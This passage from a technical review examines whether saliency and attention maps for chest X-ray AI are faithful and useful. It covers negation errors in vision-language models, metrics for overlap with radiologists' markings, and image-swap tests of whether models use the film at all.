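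The COVID-19 rating shows that maps can score poorly even when the finding is present. The maps missed some of the vertical stripes typical of that disease, and in 13 videos they mostly highlighted fat, muscle or skin. For pneumonia, they highlighted 17 of 18 areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material has filled the lung. The study had two raters and no misclassified videos, so it supports only the modest conclusion that maps work best when there is a distinct abnormality to mark.

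A misleading map of a normal image can lead to a false diagnosis as well as waste a doctor's time. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with such maps, describes a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which the maps improved doctors' accuracy only when disease was present. On normal images, they led doctors to diagnose diseases that weren't there. The doctors may have taken red patches as signs of something abnormal, which would be reasonable if the same colours marked real disease on other images.

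### The word "no" in vision-language models

Users of a vision-language model can request a map for a whole phrase, such as "no pleural effusion". The map can be meaningful only if the model distinguishes that phrase from "pleural effusion", and many models barely do.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP-type models, which convert an image and a sentence into vectors and measure how similar they are. Each model had to pick the correct description of a photograph from four options. On one collection, OpenAI's CLIP scored 82% when the correct description said something was present, but 3% when it said something was absent. Guessing would have scored 25%.

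A score so far below chance implies a systematic error. The wrong options included sentences such as "This image does not include a dog" for a photograph of a dog. A model that ignores "not" scores that sentence as a close match because the photograph does show a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the vectors for affirmative and negated sentences are often nearly identical, and they call the resulting tendency affirmation bias. Larger models in the same family did no better.

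They also tested two medical models on chest X-rays. In a control task, the models chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). In the other task, they chose between a statement that the image shows lung opacity and one that it does not. Performance was lower on the second task, by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. CONCH is a model for microscope slides, so its result may have little bearing on radiology software.

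The weakness matters for diagnosis as well as maps. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes how CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, detects a disease without having trained on labels for it. The model compares the X-ray's similarity to a sentence that asserts the disease with its similarity to a sentence that denies the disease. If the two sentences have almost the same vector, the answer depends on a small difference between two large similarity scores.

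Suppose, as a simplified example, that an image's four regions contribute 4, 1, 1 and 0 to the match with "pleural effusion", and 3.9, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 to the match with "no pleural effusion". The totals are 6 and 6.3, so the model answers "no". Both maps are brightest in the first region, and a reader would struggle to tell them apart. The differences that decided the answer (0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1) are too small to see on either map.

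This is the reverse of complement highlighting. A model that is barely affected by the word "no" can highlight the suspicious region, which a model that handles "no" properly can leave dark. The highlight may reflect only the word "effusion" in the phrase, but it makes the map look better because it seems to show that the model examined the right place before ruling out the fluid.

The test set in *NAST* (2026) pairs negated descriptions with affirmative ones that mean the same, such as "no cardiomegaly" (no enlargement of the heart) and "normal heart size". *NAST* uses the pairs to test answers, but a developer could also compare the attention maps for each pair. If the highlighted region shifts a lot when only the wording changes, much of the highlighting depends on the wording.

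The usual scoring of generated reports can make the confusion worse. If the radiologist wrote "no pleural effusion", a measure based on shared words will give "mild pleural effusion" a higher score than an unrelated sentence or no sentence. When Liu and colleagues trained their generator to maximise such a measure, it got 83.4% of the disease labels right on the larger dataset, hardly better than the 82.8% for declaring everything absent. Adding a reward for matching the labels in the radiologist's report raised this to 86.7%.

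Training on negated sentences helps too. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on millions of synthetic captions with negations, which improved accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models that write their answers and also found substantial weaknesses on questions with negations. Performance first fell and then rose as model size increased. If that pattern continues, the largest current models should have less difficulty, but a developer would need to check this for any model whose maps of negative phrases will be shown to doctors.

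### Signed maps, and evidence for and against

The simplest repair is to stop discarding information. Draelos and Carin suggest keeping negative values and using one colour scale for all scans instead of rescaling each map. A correct negative would then look mostly purple and a false alarm mostly red. An entirely purple map also represents absence fairly, since it shows that the evidence against the disease came from the whole image.

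Even this map would omit part of the reason for the answer. The regions' contributions add up to the score minus a constant, and for a rare disease that constant can make up most of the score. If 1% of the training films show the disease, a model with no evidence either way should give a probability of about 1%, which corresponds to a constant of −4.6. The answer would then be a firm "no" even if every region contributed nothing. The constant doesn't belong to any part of the film, so the display would have to show it as a number instead of a colour.

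In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (2024), Pe, Famiglini and colleagues propose showing doctors the evidence for a fracture next to the evidence against it. They hope this will discourage doctors from accepting the software's answer without thinking. They used 630 cropped X-ray images of the middle and lower spine from 151 patients, 48% of them with a fracture. Their classifier has one output for "fracture" and one for "absence of fracture", and they drew a HiResCAM map for each.

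The two maps never overlapped, as expected from the sign reversal, so the map of evidence against a fracture mostly restores the half that the software normally discards. But if the software rescales the two maps separately, it loses their relative strength. For example, a film with contributions of 3, −1, −1 and −2 gets a probability of 0.27, and one with contributions of 3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 gets 0.93, but both would get the same pair of maps.

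Pe and colleagues also tried two other designs. One takes the evidence for a fracture from a network tuned to miss few fractures and the evidence against it from a network tuned to raise few false alarms. The other trains additional networks to imitate the original maps. Four clinicians marked the fractures on 27 test images, and Pe and colleagues measured how much of the marked area each kind of map covered:

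| Source of the maps | Covered by the map for a fracture | Covered by the map against |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 26.8% | 13.2% |
| Two classifiers | 25.1% | 10.7% |
| Imitating networks | 31.5% | 7.3% |

The maps of evidence against a fracture covered less of it, as they should. These figures are hard to judge, though, because a randomly placed patch covering 13% of an image would also cover 13% of the fracture on average. The imitating networks performed best, but they aren't used to classify the image, so their maps are more plausible than the originals without being more faithful. The maps from two classifiers have a similar weakness, since the evidence for and against a fracture comes from separate calculations.

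All 27 images showed a fracture, so the study does not establish what the map of evidence against a fracture looks like on a healthy spine, where it would be the main support for the answer. Pe and colleagues also say they have not yet tested whether any of the designs improves diagnosis.

### Withholding the highlight

If a map of a negative finding is so hard to interpret, perhaps the software shouldn't draw one. In *That's the Wrong Lung!*, McInerney, Young and colleagues (2022) trained a model that matches report sentences to regions of chest X-rays, and gave it a "No Attn" token, an extra vector much like Liu and colleagues' sentinel. The token's share of the attention had a correlation of −0.47 with the presence of an abnormality, so it tended to be higher when there was nothing abnormal to highlight. McInerney and colleagues suggest using this share to decide when to show no map.

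A correlation of −0.47 is useful but fairly weak. It accounts for about 22% of the variation, so any cut-off on the token's share would hide the map for some real abnormalities and show it for some normal films. Displaying the share as a number beside the map might be safer than using it to decide whether the map appears.

Grounded reports avoid a misleading highlight by giving negative findings no box, as Bannur and colleagues do. Gale and colleagues similarly gave every hip without a fracture the same sentence. Omitting the box also fits the data, since *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) reports that 41% of the cases in PadChest-GR have no box.

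When an absent finding has no box, the reader has nothing to check. The report reads "No pneumothorax", without a box, whether the model overlooked a small pneumothorax or correctly excluded one. The missing box isn't a reliable sign of normality either, because Bannur and colleagues also leave out boxes for abnormal findings without a specific location, such as a diffuse opacity.

### Showing the search

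When a finding is absent, a doctor could check where the model searched for it. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* gives an accidental example of how to show this. It takes sentences that software had matched to boxes around parts of the chest, and cleans up the matches before using them for training. The sentence "There is no pleural effusion, pneumothorax, or pulmonary edema" originally had six boxes, all of which the cleaning removed. On each side of the chest, they covered the lung, the area where its vessels and airways enter, and the lower corner where fluid collects.

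The cleaning makes sense for training a model to point at abnormalities. But the six boxes were also a reasonable list of places to look before writing that sentence, and a reader could have checked them one by one. The cleaning can also remove too much. In another published example, a sentence that mentions extensive chronic changes at the bases of both lungs lost all six of its boxes, apparently because the sentence as a whole says there is no definite acute disease.

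Chockler and Halpern propose a version that uses fewer pixels. If doctors know the size of the smallest tumour, the software can present a "net" of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, with gaps too small for one to fit through. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a smallest tumour 16 pixels across in each direction, a net with a point every 15 pixels needs only 225 of the 50,176 pixels. The net covers the whole image evenly, so it represents a negative finding better than any red patch, but it helps only if the model is right about each point.

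They also note that an expert asked to defend "no tumour" would point to the most suspicious places and explain why they aren't tumours. For the film with contributions of 3, −1, −1 and −2, that means showing the region that contributes 3, which complement highlighting hides, with a label such as "most suspicious area, judged normal". The label is essential because a doctor who sees only a red patch may take it for disease.

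A model can also list regions that it never used. Tanida and colleagues' generator offers some protection against this because it writes each sentence from one anatomical box. For other models, hiding a listed region to see whether the answer changes works poorly for negative findings, because covering part of a healthy lung will usually leave "no effusion" in place whether or not the model used that part. A better test is to add fluid to that region of the image and see whether the model reports it.

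An image altered in this way is a counterfactual: it shows what would have to differ for the answer to change. Chockler and Halpern's second test already requires one. For a negative finding, the most informative counterfactual would show the smallest effusion that turns "no" into "yes", because the doctor would learn how much fluid the model could miss. A doctor looking for a small effusion might then disregard the software's "no".

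But the alteration has to look like real disease. Changes too small for a human to notice can also flip a network's answer, and those flips are not evidence about effusions. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (Major, Lenis and colleagues, 2020) criticises methods that blur regions or fill them with noise, because they produce diffuse and sometimes misleading maps. Its method searches for a small, focused region instead. Adding a convincing effusion requires a second model to draw it, and a doctor would then have to trust both models.

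Developers have had little pressure to solve any of this, because most tests of localisation leave out negative findings. The tests compare a map with a region marked by radiologists, and an absent finding has no region to mark. Sadanandan and Behzadan, for example, scored maps against radiologists' boxes in 637 cases and against detailed outlines in 643 others. A test could include negative findings by counting how often a model correctly draws no box, and *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* makes this possible by treating zero boxes as a valid answer. Without such a count, a method could get a perfect score even if it highlighted a region on every normal film.

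## Whether agreement with a radiologist's marking proves anything

When a radiologist has marked a finding, researchers can measure how closely a map matches the marked region. Whether a good match shows that the map points at the disease depends heavily on how the researchers score it. Many people also take a good match as a sign that the model used the disease, which is a stronger claim.

### Keeping score

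Intersection over union (IoU) requires a cut-off that turns the map into a highlighted region $H$. It divides the area that $H$ shares with the marked region $M$ by the total area that the two cover. The pointing game needs no cut-off, because it counts a hit whenever the brightest pixel falls inside $M$. The hit rate is the share of hits over a whole test set. Researchers can also add up the map's values $s_i$ inside the marked region and divide by the total, a measure that *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) calls relevance mass accuracy. In symbols,

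$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|},\qquad \text{share of mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose each film is a grid of 100 cells. A radiologist marks 8 cells on one film for a patch of pneumonia and 60 cells on another for disease throughout both lungs. The table shows how three evenly bright highlights score against each mark. The tight highlight covers 8 cells, with 6 inside the small mark and all 8 inside the large one. The broad highlight covers 40 cells, which include the whole small mark on the first film and 32 cells of the large mark on the second.

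| Highlight | Small mark: IoU | Small mark: share of mass | Large mark: IoU | Large mark: share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight (8 cells) | 0.60 | 75% | 0.13 | 100% |
| Broad (40 cells) | 0.20 | 20% | 0.47 | 80% |
| Whole film | 0.08 | 8% | 0.60 | 60% |

Colouring in the whole film gets the best IoU on the large mark, although it gives the reader no useful information. The pointing game has the same weakness, since a point chosen at random would hit the large mark 60% of the time. It also uses only the map's highest-valued pixel, so an almost uniformly red map scores a hit if that pixel falls inside the mark.

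An oversized highlight can also pass as a match for a small marking if the threshold is low. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, scores boxes at several thresholds, the lowest being 0.1. The broad highlight would pass at 0.1 even though it is five times too big.

To correct for large highlights, *SL-CBM* (2026) divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone. This raises the tight highlight's score on the large mark from 0.13 to 1, but highlighting the whole film still scores 0.60. A single highlighted cell anywhere inside the mark also gets a perfect score. Qiu prefers ordinary IoU because a method can raise its score on the other measure by drawing smaller boxes in the same place.

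Ordinary IoU has the opposite problem. The boxes that Qiu drew from class activation maps were typically 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, so even a perfectly centred box of that size could not score above 0.17. Changing either the cut-off or the rule for turning a map into a box altered the results by more than most of the improvements reported for new methods, so it's hard to compare overlap scores from different papers.

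Some measures of agreement are too lenient to be much use. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report that attention rollout maps from vision transformers agreed with radiologists' annotations on 94.7% of pixels in chest X-rays and 97.0% in mammograms. Occlusion maps from convolutional networks scored 88.1% and 94.9%. But this measure also counts a pixel as agreement when neither the map nor the radiologist marked it. In the example with the small mark, the tight highlight would score 96% and a blank map 92%. On a healthy film with no marks, the blank map would score 100%.

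### A guess that ignores the film

The heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a box in the usual spot will mark an enlarged heart correctly even without a model. To measure how much of a score comes from this kind of predictability, Qiu kept each predicted box the same size but shifted it, placed it at random or centred it on the image. For each finding, Qiu compared the original boxes with whichever of these placements scored best.

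For an enlarged heart, the best of these controls was right every time. Excluding that finding lowered the average score of class activation maps from 0.49 to 0.42. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat them on four to seven findings, so the test isn't impossibly hard. But the first dataset has only 79 to 180 boxes per finding, so a small real advantage could have gone undetected.

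Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used an even simpler guess. They averaged all the radiologists' marks in their training and validation films into one picture and used it for every patient.

They trained convolutional classifiers on 8,646 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 12,039 labelled for pneumonia, and tested eight kinds of map. To score location, they treated each map as a pixel-by-pixel prediction and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives no credit for correctly excluding the large unmarked background. As an upper benchmark, they trained networks directly on the radiologists' outlines or boxes.

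| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the radiologists' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average picture. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two others were statistically indistinguishable from the average picture, and the remaining four were worse. The average picture can't explain a model's answer because it doesn't depend on the model or the patient, yet it agreed with radiologists at least as well as seven of the eight methods.

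### The best-placed map failed the randomisation test

Arun and colleagues also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for photographs. A method passed if its maps before and after the change were less alike than the maps of two different films usually are. XRAI, whose maps agreed best with radiologists, failed on both datasets because its maps changed too little when the model lost everything it had learned.

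Only three methods passed on pneumothorax and six on pneumonia. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop passed on both. Guided Backprop had failed on photographs, so whether a method passes evidently depends on the task and the pass mark.

Scoring the randomised models' maps against the radiologists' boxes gives more direct evidence. For pneumonia, maps from two of the smoothed gradient methods matched the boxes better when the network was random than when it was trained. Maps from Guided Backprop and integrated gradients matched about equally well either way. Training the network had therefore not improved these four methods' agreement with the radiologists.

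The other two tests measured whether maps stay the same when someone trains the model again. For repeatability, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two networks of the same design, and for reproducibility they compared maps from two different designs. They used a similarity index on which identical maps score 1. On pneumothorax, repeatability ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, and reproducibility from 0.169 to 0.487. Two networks trained to outline pneumothorax scored 0.976. On pneumonia, only XRAI, at 0.836, was as repeatable as the networks trained to draw boxes, which scored 0.802.

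A low score on these tests is weaker evidence against a map than a failed randomisation test. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different signs, as Pazzani and colleagues found with birds, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not match. Still, a doctor may reasonably be annoyed if a software update moves the highlighted region but leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

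No method passed all the tests. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to detect or outline the finding if people want to know its location.

### How well radiologists match each other

An average of old marks is an easy standard to meet, and it is unreasonable to expect a perfect match with one radiologist's outline. A second radiologist's marking is a fairer comparison. CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, allows this comparison for ten findings, including support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the test X-rays, and three others marked the same X-rays independently.

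In 2022, the dataset's creators published a comparison of seven kinds of map, using convolutional classifiers. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet-121 network performed best, but its hit rate was on average 29% below the radiologists' and its IoU 24% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower and the IoU 76% lower. The maps tended to produce one large blob, and they generally did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped.

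The radiologists also disagreed with each other. Their highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart, and Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than they did for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis. So part of any gap between a map and an outline comes from ordinary disagreement about where a hazy shadow ends.

Those results describe the classifiers of their time, but two studies from 2026 found that the gap remains. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, tested a newer convolutional network and one with a built-in map. Chapagai's team tested DenseNet-121 again alongside a vision transformer, in Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

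| Study | Map | Hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienholt and colleagues | Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 0.376 | 0.814 |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Built-in map | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, vision transformer | 0.381 | 0.888 |

The two studies average over different findings, so their rows aren't directly comparable. Wienholt and colleagues include lung opacity, for which the radiologists' hit rate was only 0.559. For consolidation, the radiologists scored 0.510 and Grad-CAM 0.516. For pneumothorax, the radiologists scored 1.000 and Grad-CAM 0.195, though on very few films. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same benchmark to multimodal language models.

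Chapagai and colleagues also scored DenseNet-121's maps on films from other hospitals. The hit rate for an enlarged heart was 0.964 at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the hit rate for thickening of the lung's lining was 0.053 on films from Hanoi. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because a fixed box also finds the heart well.

### Changing the sentence but not the film

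A map shown beside a sentence should depend on the sentence as well as the image. McInerney and colleagues tested whether this holds for GLoRIA, a model trained to match chest X-rays with the text of their reports. GLoRIA divides the X-ray into 361 regions and calculates softmax attention over them for each word. The researchers averaged these weights over the sentence and compared the resulting map with bounding boxes linked to that sentence in a public dataset.

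The attention had an AUROC of 69 out of 100, meaning that a random pixel inside the boxes got more attention than a random pixel outside them 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On its own, this would suggest that the model could connect words with places reasonably well.

McInerney and colleagues then swapped "left" and "right" in the text. If the attention followed the sentence, it should have moved to the other side of the chest and agreed much less with the original boxes. But agreement hardly changed, even for sentences about only one lung, or when they substituted sentences from other reports. It fell clearly only when they used boxes from other films instead. The attention evidently depended on the film but very little on what the sentence said.

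Such a map can score 69 because the lungs fill much of a chest X-ray and most sentences refer to them. For a sentence like "No effusion is present", the boxes commonly cover both lungs, which makes them even easier to hit. The boxes also outline anatomy instead of the finding, so a sentence about one corner of a lung may come with a box around the whole lung. When McInerney and colleagues removed whole-lung boxes wherever a smaller box existed on the same side, AUROC fell only to 65, but average precision, which penalises attention outside the boxes more heavily, fell from 52 to 33.

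AUROC also depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so tiny differences in attention count as much as large ones. The average entropy of GLoRIA's attention, a measure of how evenly the weights are distributed, was about what equal weights on 340 of its 361 regions would give. Rescaling the map for display would exaggerate the slight differences between regions.

A radiologist who examined 50 cases rated the maps lower than one would expect from the AUROC. On scales from 1 to 5, the maps averaged 3.1 for how much of the relevant region they covered, 1.8 for how much of the highlighting was relevant, and 1.7 for how intuitive they were.

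McInerney and colleagues tried several ways to improve the maps, after retraining GLoRIA on a different collection of films and reports:

| Version | AUROC against the boxes |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 55.8 |
| Retrained with the "No Attn" token | 57.0 |
| Retrained, then tuned on 30 marked examples | 63.9 |
| Retrained on randomly chosen sentences | 38.9 |

Adding the "No Attn" token, which lets the model direct attention away from the image, barely changed the AUROC. Yet the radiologist rated the version with the token highest of the retrained models for both relevance and intuitiveness. Without the token, several of the models often highlighted the edges or corners of the film when they were wrong, perhaps because those areas look alike on most films.

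Tuning on 30 examples, with another 30 to decide when to stop, gave the largest gain in AUROC. It also made the model the most sensitive to swapping "left" and "right", though still not sensitive enough. But in one published example, the tuned model highlighted almost all of a large box around the left lung and nearly ignored the smaller box where the effusion was. It had apparently learned to reproduce the dataset's coarse boxes, which raises the AUROC but isn't something a radiologist would credit.

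The ratings come from one radiologist and 50 cases, so small differences between versions mean little. The display may also have lowered the ratings of the "No Attn" version, because a high weight on the token could make the rest of the map invisible. Even so, average precision had almost no correlation with that version's ratings for intuitiveness. Among the automatic measures, the overlap between the boxes and the brightest 10% of pixels tracked the ratings most closely.

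A model can match a report to a film without reliably locating what the report describes. The plain retrained model matched the film to a sentence from its own report rather than a random one 83% of the time, but its attention located the boxes only slightly better than chance.

### Faithful misses and unfaithful hits

Wienholt and colleagues describe an imaginary dataset in which every film with a fracture has an "R" marker and every film without one has an "L". A network trained on it could classify every film from the marker alone. One kind of map correctly highlights the marker, while another highlights bones at random. The faithful map would never highlight a fracture, but the random one occasionally would by chance, so it would score higher on any measure of overlap with the fractures.

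If a model relies on a shortcut outside the region a radiologist marked, a faithful map should highlight the shortcut and so disagree with the marking. The shortcut need not be as obvious as a letter on the film. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* discusses a brain-scan dataset in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A model trained on those scans might use both the tumour and its surroundings. A map that showed only the tumour would then match the radiologist's marking but omit some of the evidence the model used.

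A map can miss the region a radiologist marked even if the network uses no shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues tested the built-in map of a network that cuts the film into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Information can't move between patches, so the raw map shows exactly what each patch contributed. It still missed the marked region more than half the time. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist outlines the whole organ, while a network may need only part of its edge.

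Qiu's PACE method shows how overlap can improve while faithfulness gets worse. PACE multiplies a classifier's map by a second map from a separate network trained without disease labels. The second map shows how unusual each part of the film is compared with the same part of 1,000 other chest X-rays. In an exploratory comparison with boxes of matched size, PACE improved strict overlap with radiologists' boxes on both datasets. But when Qiu hid parts of the film and measured how the classifier's score changed, PACE matched those changes less closely than either class activation maps or Grad-CAM did. This makes sense because the second map comes from a network that the classifier doesn't use.

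An overlap score therefore tests the model and the map together. A miss could mean that the model relied on something outside the mark, or that the map misrepresents what the model used. To tell which, someone would already need to know that the map was faithful or that the model relied on the finding, and usually they know neither. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that annotations show where the target is, but nobody can annotate the evidence inside a model.

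Agreement can show that a classifier's internal features contain information about where an abnormality is. A nodule can be almost anywhere in the lungs, so a map that located small nodules far more often than a fixed guess must contain information about their location. If the map came from the classifier alone, that information must also be in the classifier's features. But the classifier might not use it to decide whether a nodule is present, just as the hip-fracture network's features contained details about the fracture that its yes-or-no answer may not have needed.

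Some of Chapagai and colleagues' results fit the more hopeful interpretation. On the Stanford films, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.541 over all marked findings and 0.687 over those it had correctly detected, as one would expect if its correct answers were often based on the finding. For the vision transformer, however, the hit rate fell from 0.368 to 0.151. Grad-CAM may be responsible for this drop, since Chapagai and colleagues consider it a poor explainer for that model.

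They also checked whether a positive output is more likely to be correct when its map is well placed. New films don't come with a radiologist's box, so they measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, a much cruder test than overlap with a finding. For DenseNet-121, this measure separated correct from false positives with an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing. In Hanoi, the AUC was 0.618. The model's confidence did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685 respectively.

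A map can also stay the same while the model's output gets worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's AUC fell by 8.6% without affecting its map. The map's overlap with a radiologist's marking would have been the same before and after the alteration.

### Directing the reader's eye

People who want maps for checking reports can reply that they need to know where to look, not how the model works. Overlap with a radiologist's marking is the right measure for that purpose, and a map like PACE could be a good choice even though it is less faithful, if its advantage in overlap holds up on new films.

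This reply is sound, but it sets a different standard. A map meant to direct the eye has to be more accurate than a guess at the usual location, for findings that readers might otherwise miss. Lung lesions are a much better test of this than the heart, which readers can find without help, and they are where the maps in the original CheXlocalize study fell furthest behind radiologists. Irrelevant highlighting also sends the reader to places with nothing to see, which McInerney and colleagues point out defeats the aim of saving time.

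It also weakens the case for deriving the location from a classifier. A network trained on radiologists' marks did better than every map that Arun and colleagues tested, so a developer who only wants to point at the finding has no reason to prefer the classifier's map. The display should then describe the box as the likely location of the finding, without suggesting that it shows why the model gave its answer.

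Overlap scores also overstate how helpful maps are to a reader, because they usually include only films on which the finding is present. At Stanford, only 53% of DenseNet-121's positive outputs were correct, and its hit rate on correctly detected findings was 0.687. Together, these figures imply that the map's brightest point would have led a reader to a real finding in roughly 36 of every 100 positive outputs.

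## Whether the answer depends on the image at all

Overlap scores don't measure whether the model used the X-ray. A language model can often answer a question about an X-ray without the image, because it has learned which findings are common and how reports usually describe them. Software can still draw an attention map for such an answer. Even if that map closely matches a radiologist's marking, it can't justify the answer, because the model would have given the same answer for any other X-ray.

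A direct check is to keep the question and change the film. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download. Five were vision-language models, two of them medical. Two were language models that received only the question, as text-only controls. The last was a vision-only reference, the image encoder RAD-DINO with a simple classifier for each finding, which received the film and ignored the wording of the question.

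The systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present. It was present in all 452 that came with a box drawn by a radiologist, and in 650 of the other 1,400. The remaining 696 questions asked whether a report sentence described the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contained a planted error.

### Swapping the patient

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a film shows a pneumothorax. In the same-label swap, the researchers replace the film with another patient's film that also shows a pneumothorax, so the answer should stay "yes". In the opposite-label swap, the new film shows no pneumothorax, so the answer should change to "no".

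Lotfinia and colleagues calculate two rates from the questions a system got right on the original film. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap. If a model has 100 correct answers, of which 80 survive the first swap and 50 change under the second, its UAR is 80% and its OFR is 50%. The 50 changes prove little by themselves, because a model that reacts erratically to any new film would also change some answers. But only 20 changed when the label stayed the same, so the label accounts for the other 30:

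$$\mathrm{OFR}-(100-\mathrm{UAR})=50-(100-80)=30.$$

A model that always gives the same answer gets zero, and so does one that changes its answers at random.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy where the film is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (vision only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 72.2% (presence questions only) | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 63.4% |
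| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 46.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no film) | 0% | 0% | 55.3% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no film) | 0% | 0% | 40.7% | 43.3% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of "yes" questions and the share of "no" questions that a system gets right, so a system that gives the same answer to every question scores 50%.

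The systems fall into three groups. Four use the image. One, Mistral-Small, is unstable, because it changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. Three ignore the image. Two of these never received one, and the third, LLaVA-Med, is a medical model that received the image but said "yes" to every question it answered. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital.

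When the label reversed, the four image users kept about half of their correct answers, which were then wrong. Ordinary mistakes could produce the same number, so it doesn't show that the models ignored the film half the time. A model that examines every film but wrongly finds disease on half of the healthy ones will also keep half of its correct "yes" answers. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the difference between the two kinds of change equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one on the replacement films. For Gemma, the difference was 30.9 points, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The image users scored 62.3% to 68.5% on the original films, so they did about as well on the replacements.

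These totals don't show whether a model reads every film poorly or reads some well and ignores the rest. The results for individual findings suggest that the second is at least partly true. The image users changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation when the label reversed. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%, so their answers hardly depended on the film.

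A model can pass the swap test without using the finding, because the replacement film comes from a different patient and may also differ in tubes, other diseases and the direction of the X-ray beam. A model that recognises pneumothorax from the chest tube would pass. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only swaps between films taken from the same direction, the image users' differences ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all swaps.

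### How well a model can score without the film

MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without receiving a film, higher than two of the vision-language models. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma with the film, because it answered "yes" to 92.6% of all the presence questions. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on those 452 questions. On the 1,400 mixed questions, answering "yes" so often gave it a score of 46.4%, lower than the 53.6% for always answering "no".

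The 452 questions come from MS-CXR, one of the datasets Mall and colleagues used to test Harrison.Rad's maps. A high rate of correct answers on films with marked findings is poor evidence that a model used the film, even though such films are the natural choice for testing location.

On the 1,976 questions that can't be answered properly without the film, all four models that used the image beat the text-only control. RAD-DINO's balanced accuracy was 16.5 points higher than the control's, Gemma's 10.4, Qwen's 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5's 4.6. The film therefore helps, though it helps Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 less than their accuracy might lead a buyer to expect.

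Two radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding in question and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the systems. The radiologists had the advantage of sharper images, 512 pixels across instead of 224. On a second set of 80 films, three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while the text-only control scored 83.8% and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. The finding was present on all 80, so a comparison using only this set would rank a system that ignores the film above every radiologist.

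### "No" as a default answer

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every film with one image of random noise, and then with one photograph of a cat. The three vision-language models that use the image answered "no" to every presence question about either picture, except those that Gemma declined to answer. Gemma declined 840 of the 1,852 questions about the noise and 1,599 of those about the cat, usually with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

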